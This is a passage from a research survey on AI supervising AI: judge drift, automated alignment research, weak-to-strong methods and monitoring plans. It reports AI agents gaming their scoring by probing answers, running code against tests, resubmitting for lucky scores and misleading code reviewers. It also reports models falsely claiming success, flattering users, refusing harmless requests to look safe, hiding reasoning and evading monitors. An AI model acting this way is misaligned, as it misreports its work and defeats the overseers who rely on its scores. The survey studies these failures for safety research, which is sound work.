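The condition concerns only requests where the user is wrong. Because most requests contain no false belief, a judge can favour accurate replies on average and still make sycophancy worse. The council's judge might score memos sensibly except when an official's request includes a mistaken belief about shops. To find out in advance, the council would have to compare the judge's scores on pairs of memos, where one accepts the official's belief and the other corrects it.

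### How far to trust each substitute

Most of these findings rest on a stronger judge, so it matters whether stronger judges agree with people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, in the range reported for agreement between human experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

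The weak judge was therefore only about four to six points further from the experts than the strong one. Training made this difference much larger, which is a reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test. The comparison also used replies from GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of these judges, so the panel's accuracy could be lower on replies from a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

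A change in the gap between two judges' scores is better evidence than the size of the gap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes having a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the policy on unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps. A constant difference in harshness would leave the gap unchanged, so a growing gap means the policy is changing in a way the two judges value differently. It doesn't show which judge is right. If replies grow longer and the stronger judge dislikes long replies, the gap will grow even if readers are happy with them. And if both judges share a blind spot, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gap may not grow at all.

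Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write replies, and measured how probable those replies would have been without the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the difference is −0.3. This difference moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

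In all four main runs this difference closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. GPT-4o-mini's own score was highest at or near the end, so it didn't show when the panel's score had started to fall. However, the practical gain was small. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when GPT-4o-mini's score was highest would have left the panel's score at most 1.8% below its best. The method also relies on the rubric being right, so it can't detect when the rubric rewards the wrong things.

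The traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments are easier to measure. GPT-4o-mini scored them, but its scores never entered the training, so training didn't reward any model for exploiting its mistakes. A judge too weak to train against may therefore still be useful for measurement. But twelve questions per trait can't cover every way a trait might appear, and the models could have changed in ways nobody chose to measure.

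People reading the outputs found the invented usage policies that GPT-OSS-120B had rewarded. They noticed them because a refusal is obviously not the story or memo the user asked for. Readers would not notice a false belief that they share with the judges.

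## Reports from working systems: automated alignment research and a withdrawn model update

Researchers designed the experiments discussed so far to study supervision itself. Developers also use models to supervise models in their ordinary work, and some have published the results. The best example with an unclear target is automated alignment research, where AI agents look for ways to make other AI models behave as their developers intend.

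Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible future in which Agent N works with people on how to align its successor, Agent N+1. Their research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect every later one.

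Developers want to know whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't test this directly because giving it the chance would be unsafe. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's activations, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what these results imply about the powerful model.

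The experiments below automate a smaller part of this work. Agents search for training methods that raise a score, and people choose the score.

### A research problem with a hidden answer key

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles human supervision of a more capable AI. A weak model labels training examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to make the student as good as it would have been with correct labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

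PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, sharing their findings on a forum. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

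The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test set. Some agents worked out the correct labels for the five questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a 1,000-question test with the accuracies above, five extra correct answers would add only 0.025 to the PGR, so this alone could not explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Agents also tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one, which could have added more.

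On a separate coding task, agents were supposed to learn from the weak teacher's labels but ran the code against tests instead. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each patch. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected such tricks.

The researchers also tested two of the agents' methods on tasks the agents had not developed them for. Only the settings could be changed. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The gains therefore extended beyond the original test set, but they depended on the task.

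A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a half-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The failed trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude.

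The researchers scored the agents against an answer key, although the agents were looking for ways to supervise a model without one. Anthropic acknowledges that having an answer key made the problem it chose unusually well suited to automation.

### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a task closer to alignment itself. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy, deception, unsupported claims and prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in the text it is processing. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote training programs and sent the trained models to a separate evaluator. They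 could not use a stronger model to write training data.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. For example, a model that rises from 0.60 to 0.70 closes 25% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve.

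The improvements were often partial. On sycophancy, the best method scored 26.4% overall. It closed 67.7% of the distance on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, which implies about 8% on the third.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of two points, the top scorer would appear about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents. The result shows that agents can produce and test useful ideas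 for about $4 an hour.

### Checks the agents did not optimise

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They then used Petri, an audit in which one model invents situations meant to draw out bad behaviour and a judge rates the conversation. The chosen methods improved the results for almost every failure and conversation length, and worked on larger models. This is good evidence that agents can correct a known fault and that the correction holds beyond the tests they optimise for.

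The checks were not fully independent, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the audits and could share blind spots with the Claude agents. However, the agents in these runs received no audit scores, so they had no direct way to learn what the auditor would miss.

Using several benchmarks mattered. When agents working on prompt injection optimised for only one, their best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and on a third it did worse than no training (−11.9%).

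Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two failures. Lower audit scores are better.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved most of the gain. Those with higher benchmark scores did little better in the audit and no better on deception, although the difference on deception was within the margin of error. The benchmarks may have provided no more useful information, or the small models may have reached their limits. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations from slow but continuing improvement.

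All ten of the agents' reported methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These passed the evaluator's capability check because the check had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents optimised for audit scores on ten safety dimensions. The highest-scoring model reached 48.02, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed scored 21.61. The researchers had added the check for excessive refusals in advance because they expected refusal to be an easy way to look safe. Without this check, the agents would have selected the less helpful model.

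The run that most resembled one model generation training the next used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, the best attempt scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out benchmark for this run. The early version had already received some alignment training. The result therefore shows that a weaker model can raise a stronger model's audit score, but not that it can align the stronger model.

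A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each flagged case, so the figure leaves out any cheating the monitoring missed.

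### How honest research could produce a false assurance

In the experiments above, people chose the scores beforehand. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a full research programme would also depend on judgements that no such score captures, and that such a programme could go badly wrong even if no agent was scheming.

Their argument starts with the overall safety assessment, which has to be accurate as well as reassuring. To produce one, researchers must combine many uncertain findings and decide what results on proxies imply about a more capable model. Both tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so agents trained on reviewers' approval will keep making the mistakes that reviewers miss.

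Bowkis and colleagues expect these mistakes to be harder to find than those in human research. Agents may make errors that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model that it is being tested. They may also produce more work than reviewers can check, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. If agents later design the measures as well as optimise for them, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

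Correct findings can still lead to a false conclusion if they rely on the same false assumption. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result. Each result is certain if the model is safe and has a 50% chance of occurring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the probability falls only to about 9%. Further papers with the same assumption will hardly reduce it.

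In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later correction, because a developer might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous model. Agents would therefore have to make these judgements reliably the first time. Existing methods for dividing a question into easier parts don't solve the problem, because someone still has to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

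The paper's argument is mainly conceptual. As early signs of trouble, it cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. These faults are relatively easy to catch. Nobody has yet measured whether agents' research contains more undetected errors than comparable human research, or whether such errors become harder to find as agents improve.

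### Replies from the optimists

The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, responded that in their experiments "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method works. The later version refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations that people specify in advance, and replaces "reliably" in the title with "well-characterized". The revised claim is easier to defend, because people had selected the benchmarks after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, and language models graded some of the answers. Human judgement still mattered, but mostly before the search began. The failure with a single benchmark shows how much the results depend on which benchmarks people choose.

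Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong experiment, has a more general reason for optimism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours while he was at OpenAI, he extended to alignment research the familiar claim that evaluation is easier than generation. The weak-to-strong experiment gives this some support, since the researchers spent much less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them, though they had correct labels to check against. Evaluation can also be easier than generation and still not be reliable enough. A safety assessment that takes a year to write might take only a month to review, but the reviewers may still miss an assumption they share with the agents.

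In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He recalls worrying behaviour in early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often cheated on software tests, and o3, which often lied. He thinks developers have since become fairly good at aligning existing models, and that a sufficiently trustworthy model could do a lot of research on how to align more powerful ones.

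This answers the worry about agents that sabotage research better than it answers Bowkis and colleagues, who assume that the first agent isn't scheming. An honest agent could still combine the evidence wrongly. But the history Leike describes does weaken the claim that alignment has no safe way to learn from failure, because developers saw some failures in deployed models while the consequences were limited and could work on them before the next release. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether dangerous failures will first appear in milder forms. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike's warning that even if a problem is solvable, people still have to solve it.

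In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith accepts that automation could fail in many ways but argues that developers should try extremely hard to make it work. If AI agents speed up the development of more capable systems while safety research still depends on scarce human labour, safety research may fall behind. This is a reason to invest in automating it, including in better ways to check the automated work, but it doesn't make any particular safety assessment more accurate.

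### A withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The withdrawn ChatGPT update is only partly an example of recursive supervision, because the proxy that OpenAI considers a likely cause of its sycophancy came largely from users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

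For example, suppose the main signal scores correcting a mistaken user 0.10 points higher than agreeing, while user ratings score agreeing 0.20 points higher. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, correcting the user earns more. If they make up 40%, agreeing earns more, although neither signal has changed.

Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company released the update despite the testers' doubts because the other results were favourable, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether people liked the replies, so both would favour flattery if people like it.

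OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the company changed several things at once and published no comparison that removed only the new reward. Developers also choose what to publish. They have reason to explain a public failure, but little reason to report that testers had doubts about an update that turned out well. The episode therefore shows that a harmful change can pass several kinds of review, but not how often expert doubts should outweigh favourable numbers. Selective publication can also make successful automated research look more typical than it is.

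OpenAI could correct this mistake within days because users recognised the flattery and the company could restore the earlier model. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with models whose faults people might not recognise until it is too late to withdraw the models.

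## Tests of what holds supervision to its target

OpenAI could correct its GPT-4o update because users noticed something that the training reward did not capture. Remedies for drift differ in whether they add such information. An outside check on whether an answer is right does add it, so it can move a policy from a wrong answer to a right one. Penalizing movement away from the initial model, or restarting from that model in each generation, only slows drift, because the initial model contains no information about which of its answers are wrong.

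He and colleagues found that design choices in self-generated rewards affected when training collapsed but did not prevent it. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that several other stabilising methods delay collapse but cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong. One of these methods rewards a reply for matching the majority answer to a paraphrase of the same question. This exposes mistakes that depend on wording, but a model that overestimates the harm road charges do to shops will probably do so however the council phrases its request.

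### A proof check on the majority answer

Adding a little outside information to a self-generated reward may not be enough. Suppose the reward gives weight 1 − w to matching the policy's majority answer and weight w to an outside judge. As before, J is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones. If the majority is wrong, the right answer earns more than the majority answer only if

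wJ > 1 − w, or w > 1/(1 + J)

Even a perfect judge needs more than half the weight, and a judge with J = 0.7 needs about 59%.

The outside check can instead determine whether the majority answer earns any reward. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The model being trained answers each mathematics problem eight times. Other software translates the problem and the most common answer into a formal statement and looks for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, every reply with that answer earns a point.

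If the search finds no proof of the majority answer, the answer may be wrong or the search may have failed. A fallback reward then slightly penalises the majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining answers. For example, if four replies give 12, three give 36 and one gives 40, the rewards are −0.0025 for each 12, 0.086 for each 36 and −0.25 for the 40. The policy therefore shifts towards answering 36, although the only evidence for 36 is that it was the second most common answer and no proof of 12 was found.

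The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Proof check with fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof check, no reward without a proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Language model as judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
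| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |

The proof check did about as well as the answer key on all three models, but its lead over majority voting is less certain than it looks in the table. In another variation, the fallback rewarded the majority answer even without a proof. By the paper's formula, this is the same reward as a plain majority vote, since the majority answer earns a point either way. Yet this variation averaged 28.26 on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 32.64 for the plain vote, and 34.16 on the larger one, compared with 41.42. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the low scores to rewarding unproved answers, but the plain vote rewards them too. Differences between runs or in implementation are a likelier cause, and both gaps are larger than the proof check's lead over the plain vote, which was 2.8 and 2.5 points.

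The proof check also makes mistakes. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right answers. For a language model acting as judge, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. If 60% of the proposed answers were right, the proof check would accept about 24% of the wrong ones (J = 0.64) and the judge about 46% (J = 0.50). As Gupta and Joshi explain, Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so the check can accept a wrong answer when that statement doesn't express the original problem. One audit of five formal benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were true for trivial reasons.

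Even an unreliable check can add information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a tool-based verifier whose precision was only 25–39%. Training beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when the verifier's verdicts changed the weight of each vote, but it got worse when the verdicts determined which answers to discard.

A proof check works without stored answers, but only on questions that someone can state formally. The council could use one to check the arithmetic in a memo's revenue table, but it has no formal statement of what makes a memo lead to a good decision.

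### Labels for a fifth of the problems

If outside labels are expensive, a developer can buy them for only some problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested how to choose these problems. They measured a label's value by how much it would change the training update. GRPO gives each reply an advantage, which is its reward adjusted for the rest of the group. A label's value is the distance between the list of advantages under the right answer and the list under the majority answer.

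Suppose four of eight replies give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and one gives another wrong answer. The distance between the advantages computed from the most common answer and those computed from the correct label is 5.3. If the same four agree but none of the eight replies is right, the correct label gives every reply an advantage of zero, and the distance is 2.8. If the most common answer is right, the distance is 0. Correct labels therefore help most when some of the policy's replies are right but a wrong answer is more common.

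Calculating this value requires the answer key, so the practical method, CARE, estimates it. CARE trains small classifiers on the labels collected so far to predict whether a majority answer is right and how much a correction would change the update. It then requests labels for the doubtful problems with the highest predicted value, keeps the problems whose majority answers look reliable, and discards the rest.

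The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Ideal targeting" uses the answer key to choose which 20% of problems to label and keeps the majority answers for the rest.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20%, random | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20%, ideal targeting | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
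| 20%, CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

The averages support a narrower claim than Gupta and Joshi's summary of this study, which says that labels prevented collapse when targeted but not when random. Ideal targeting beat random choice by 4.1 points on the largest model and 2.8 on the middle one, but did not beat it on the smallest. CARE did better than ideal targeting on all three, although it could only predict which labels would be valuable, so much of its advantage probably came from discarding doubtful problems. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained only on the labelled problems, every selection method tested this way, including random choice, did better than it had with majority answers added.

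In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfect judge had to intervene often, perhaps because the faulty judge kept rewarding mistakes between the perfect judge's turns. CARE, by contrast, gives no reward on the problems it discards.

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and full labels, and on the smallest model it matched full labels with a 40% label budget. But its stated aim was to maximise accuracy at the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and finding that checkpoint requires more trusted labels.

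On a fuzzy task, expert verdicts could replace labels, and discarding doubtful cases doesn't require an answer key. But classifiers trained on those verdicts would also learn any false beliefs the experts share.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert knows the right answer, but each can reject some wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from these rejections.

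Suppose the council has 400 records of sudden falls in traffic, each with one main cause: a rail opening, roadworks, a fuel price rise or a school holiday. The council has a specialist for each cause. For each record, it picks one at random and asks only whether that specialist's cause was responsible. About 100 answers will be yes, which reveals the cause, and the other 300 will be no, which rules out one of the four causes.

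Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of those 300 records on which it avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer avoids it two times in three, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong options. Therefore

q = A + (1 − A) · 2/3, which gives A = 3q − 2

If the model chooses the ruled-out option on 30 of the 300 records, q is 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 70%. Counting how often it avoids the option would have given 90%. With K options, the estimated accuracy is A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

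Rejections carry less information than full answers. The variance of the estimate from n rejections is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, so the standard error in this example is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 full answers. Matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections, which is about 3.9 times as many here and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues also combine the estimates from the two kinds of answer, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Including the 100 confirmed causes this way reduces the standard error to 3.4 points.

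On a set of medical abstracts, full labels gave an estimated accuracy of 70.4%, rejections 68.8% and the combination 69.7%. Yin and colleagues also used rejections to guide two programs that search for better ways to arrange model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but the paper reports the better score from two versions of the measure.

The experiments simulated the specialists from answer keys, so every rejection was correct, but real specialists make mistakes. If each specialist wrongly rejected their own cause in 10% of the cases where it was responsible, and these mistakes were unrelated to the model's, a true accuracy of 70% would be measured as 64%. A policy trained on the score could also learn to avoid whatever the specialists tend to reject, which would make the estimate too high.

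The estimator works without a complete answer key, but each question must have one correct option. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy needs a new definition when the truth is ambiguous. Their method could help the council find out why traffic fell, but not decide how to weigh commuters' time against residents' air quality.

### From tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot

The remedies so far add information about the tasks the policy trains on. Another approach is to accept imperfect supervision and rely on the policy to generalise beyond it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. In easy-to-hard generalisation, training on tasks people can judge reliably also improves performance on harder ones.

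Researchers usually measure weak-to-strong generalisation by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's improvement over the teacher divided by the improvement possible with correct labels. A high PGR depends on the student not learning the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the ceiling is 100%. If its mistakes are random, the correct answer is still the more common label for every kind of question, so a student could learn to be right every time, for a PGR of 1. If half the mistakes follow a pattern that the student learns, the student reaches 85%, for a PGR of 0.5. If all of them do, the student stays at 70% and the PGR is 0.

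In a 2024 talk, Leike described mixed results from OpenAI's early experiments with models from the GPT-4 series. Some teachers had used 10,000 times less computing power in training than their students. On ordinary language tasks, students often did clearly better than their teachers. On reward modelling, judging which of two replies is better, they improved very little. He took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback would not keep working for much stronger models, though he noted that people differ from small models. Reward modelling is also a fuzzier task than the ordinary language tasks.

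Later work shows that the outcome depends strongly on the method and on the distance between teacher and student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested text classifiers on data unlike their training data. A 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher was right 68.17% of the time, and the ceiling for its 8-billion-parameter student was 72.15%. Training directly on the teacher's labels brought the student to 68.60%, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 11%. The paper's own method, which used three teachers, reached 71.14%, a PGR of about 75%. An ordinary ensemble of three teachers had a PGR of only 7%. These PGR figures exaggerate the practical difference, because the entire gap was about four points and each point of accuracy adds about 25 points of PGR.

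*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size. This result favours small steps between generations, as do some of Engels and colleagues' calculations. In 2026, Anthropic's agents recovered nearly the whole gap on one task, but the method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no clear improvement. High scores on small models therefore don't show that a method will work on the models developers release.

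Anthropic suggests easy-to-hard training for cases where supervision of hard tasks is consistently wrong, because training on those tasks would reward the policy for copying the errors. The council could train its writer on road charges that other cities introduced ten years ago, whose effects are now known, and then ask it about a new scheme. No judge would reward or correct a mistaken forecast about the new scheme.

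The two approaches can also share a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows an answer, so developers can avoid replacing good answers with weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained such a classifier on one set of science questions and found that it generalized to some extent to other subjects and difficulty levels.

Both approaches can run without an answer key for the hard tasks, although calculating a PGR requires one. They can bring out knowledge that the strong model already has, but the supervisor can't use them to determine whether the knowledge is there, so they don't supply the target as a label does.

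### A fixed written standard

Developers also try to hold models to a written standard, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's model specification. The standard doesn't change when the policy's answers change, so a mistake can't become part of it just by becoming more common.

How much of the target a written standard can supply depends on the question. When no single answer is right, a decision can set the standard. For example, the council could rule that cleaner air justifies up to five minutes' delay for each commuter, and its judges could then apply that limit. A ruling cannot settle an empirical question. If the standard included the false claim that road charges ruin shops, a judge that followed it faithfully would reward false memos.

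A model also has to interpret the text, and models differ in how well they do this. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 18 judges applied the same individual rubric criteria. On the harder half of the disputed items, their balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. This measure averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that a reply meets and on criteria that it fails, so guessing scores 50%, and the weakest judge did only slightly better.

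More precise wording can reduce such disagreement and still make the standard worse. Suppose the council lets models propose revisions and adopts those that make judges agree more often. Changing "adequately supported" to "cites at least two sources" might raise agreement from 70% to 98%, because any judge can count sources, but irrelevant sources would then count as support. A written standard remains an external anchor only if the models it governs cannot influence its wording.

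People can also change a standard. Anthropic and OpenAI revise their own documents, so they can fix a clause that works badly but can also relax one that their models fail. The council could guard against both risks by keeping a file of past memos with experts' verdicts and reasons. Before the council adopted new wording, someone who does not benefit from a higher score would apply the old and new versions to these memos and examine every verdict that changed.

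### Signals kept out of training

A policy has no direct incentive to manipulate a signal that never affects its reward. The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, could be one such signal. OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was to keep it from its automated graders. If a grader read the reasoning and took off points for a plan to invent a citation, the policy could earn the points back by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. A grader that sees only the answer cannot directly reward the policy for leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

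This protection is incomplete because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for the answer can still change how the model reasons. Anthropic also warns that models may misrepresent their reasoning even when they haven't been rewarded for it. Its researchers think monitoring a model's activations is promising because these would be hard for the model to control. But a monitor developed on artificial examples of bad behaviour may fail on the bad behaviour a model actually develops.

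Separate auditors have had some success. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the experiments with planted preferences, an auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge. Other detectors have done less well. On artificial examples of cheating by coding agents, letting a detector compare ten attempts raised its macro-F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.4 for cheating that depended on the meaning of the code.

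Developers may want to train on a monitoring signal that works, but they then need another signal for monitoring. In one experiment in the same survey, researchers found a direction in a small model's activations that tracked cheating on programming tasks. Reducing the reward for replies that scored high on this direction cut cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of correct solutions from 1.2% to 12.0%. But it also created an incentive to cheat in ways that the direction didn't measure.

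Choosing between models can also make a signal less reliable. If the council saves 20 versions of its writer and releases the one an auditor rates highest, the choice favours versions that happen to fool the auditor, even though the auditor never affected a reward.

Even without an answer key, a developer can use signals kept out of training to detect that something has changed, and then stop training. But to know what the policy should have done instead, the developer needs someone who can recognise a good answer.

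### A monitoring plan for the council's memos

Suppose the council trains its memo writer for ten rounds against a model judge that accepts or rejects each memo. Experts judge 600 memos before training starts and 202 new ones after each round, all on requests kept out of training. They do not see the judge's verdict or know which round a memo comes from. They judge a few memos more than once to check whether their standards have shifted.

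The experts assess whether each memo meets the written rubric and whether its advice is sound. The council plots both results beside the judge's acceptance rate for the same memos. The most important figure is the judge's acceptance rate minus the share of memos with sound advice.

The sample size depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Score each memo 1 if only the judge approves it, −1 if only the experts find it sound, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the gap g. If they disagree on a share D of the memos, the variance is D − g². Suppose they disagree on 20% of memos at the start, equally in both directions, so the gap is 0 and the variance is 0.20. Later the judge wrongly accepts 15% and wrongly rejects 5%, which makes the gap ten points and the variance 0.19. With n memos in the later round, the standard error of the change is

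SE = √(0.20/600 + 0.19/n)

For the council to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point increase with a conventional 5% test, 0.10 must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × SE, which gives n = 202. Detecting a ten-point gap in a single round, without comparing it to the start, takes about 149 memos. Detecting a ten-point increase between two samples of equal size takes about 306 in each. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 40% of memos, these numbers would roughly double.

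With 600 and 202 memos, the standard error is 3.6 points. The stopping rule is therefore to pause training when the measured gap has grown by more than 7 points (1.96 × 3.6) since the start. Here is how a run might look without a pause:

| Round | Judge accepts | Experts: meets the rubric | Experts: sound advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 65% | 64% | 2 |
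| 2 | 72% | 70% | 67% | 5 |
| 3 | 77% | 74% | 66% | 11 |
| 4 | 81% | 79% | 63% | 18 |

The rule would stop this run after round 3. The memos are still better than at the start, so by the definition used here the judge is overstating a real improvement. But between rounds 2 and 4 its acceptance rate rises while the share of sound memos falls, which is drift if the fall is real. Based on the experts' other verdict, the judge's misapplication of the rubric accounts for 3 points of the 11-point gap in round 3, and memos that meet the rubric but give unsound advice account for the other 8. The council should therefore revise the rubric before paying for a better judge.

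Even if nothing is wrong, ten checks have up to about a one in five chance of triggering at least one pause. After an alarm, the council can have experts judge another 202 memos before it discards any work. If the new sample confirms the problem, the council can return to the model from round 2. That model's score of 67% has a standard error of about 3.3 points and may be high partly by luck, so the council needs new memos to estimate the model's quality. At 20 minutes per memo, the initial sample and ten regular checks take about 870 hours of expert time.

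Repairing a faulty judge doesn't remove the need for monitoring. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge retrained on phrases known to fool it. The average number of wrong answers it accepted during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that such errors had caused. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

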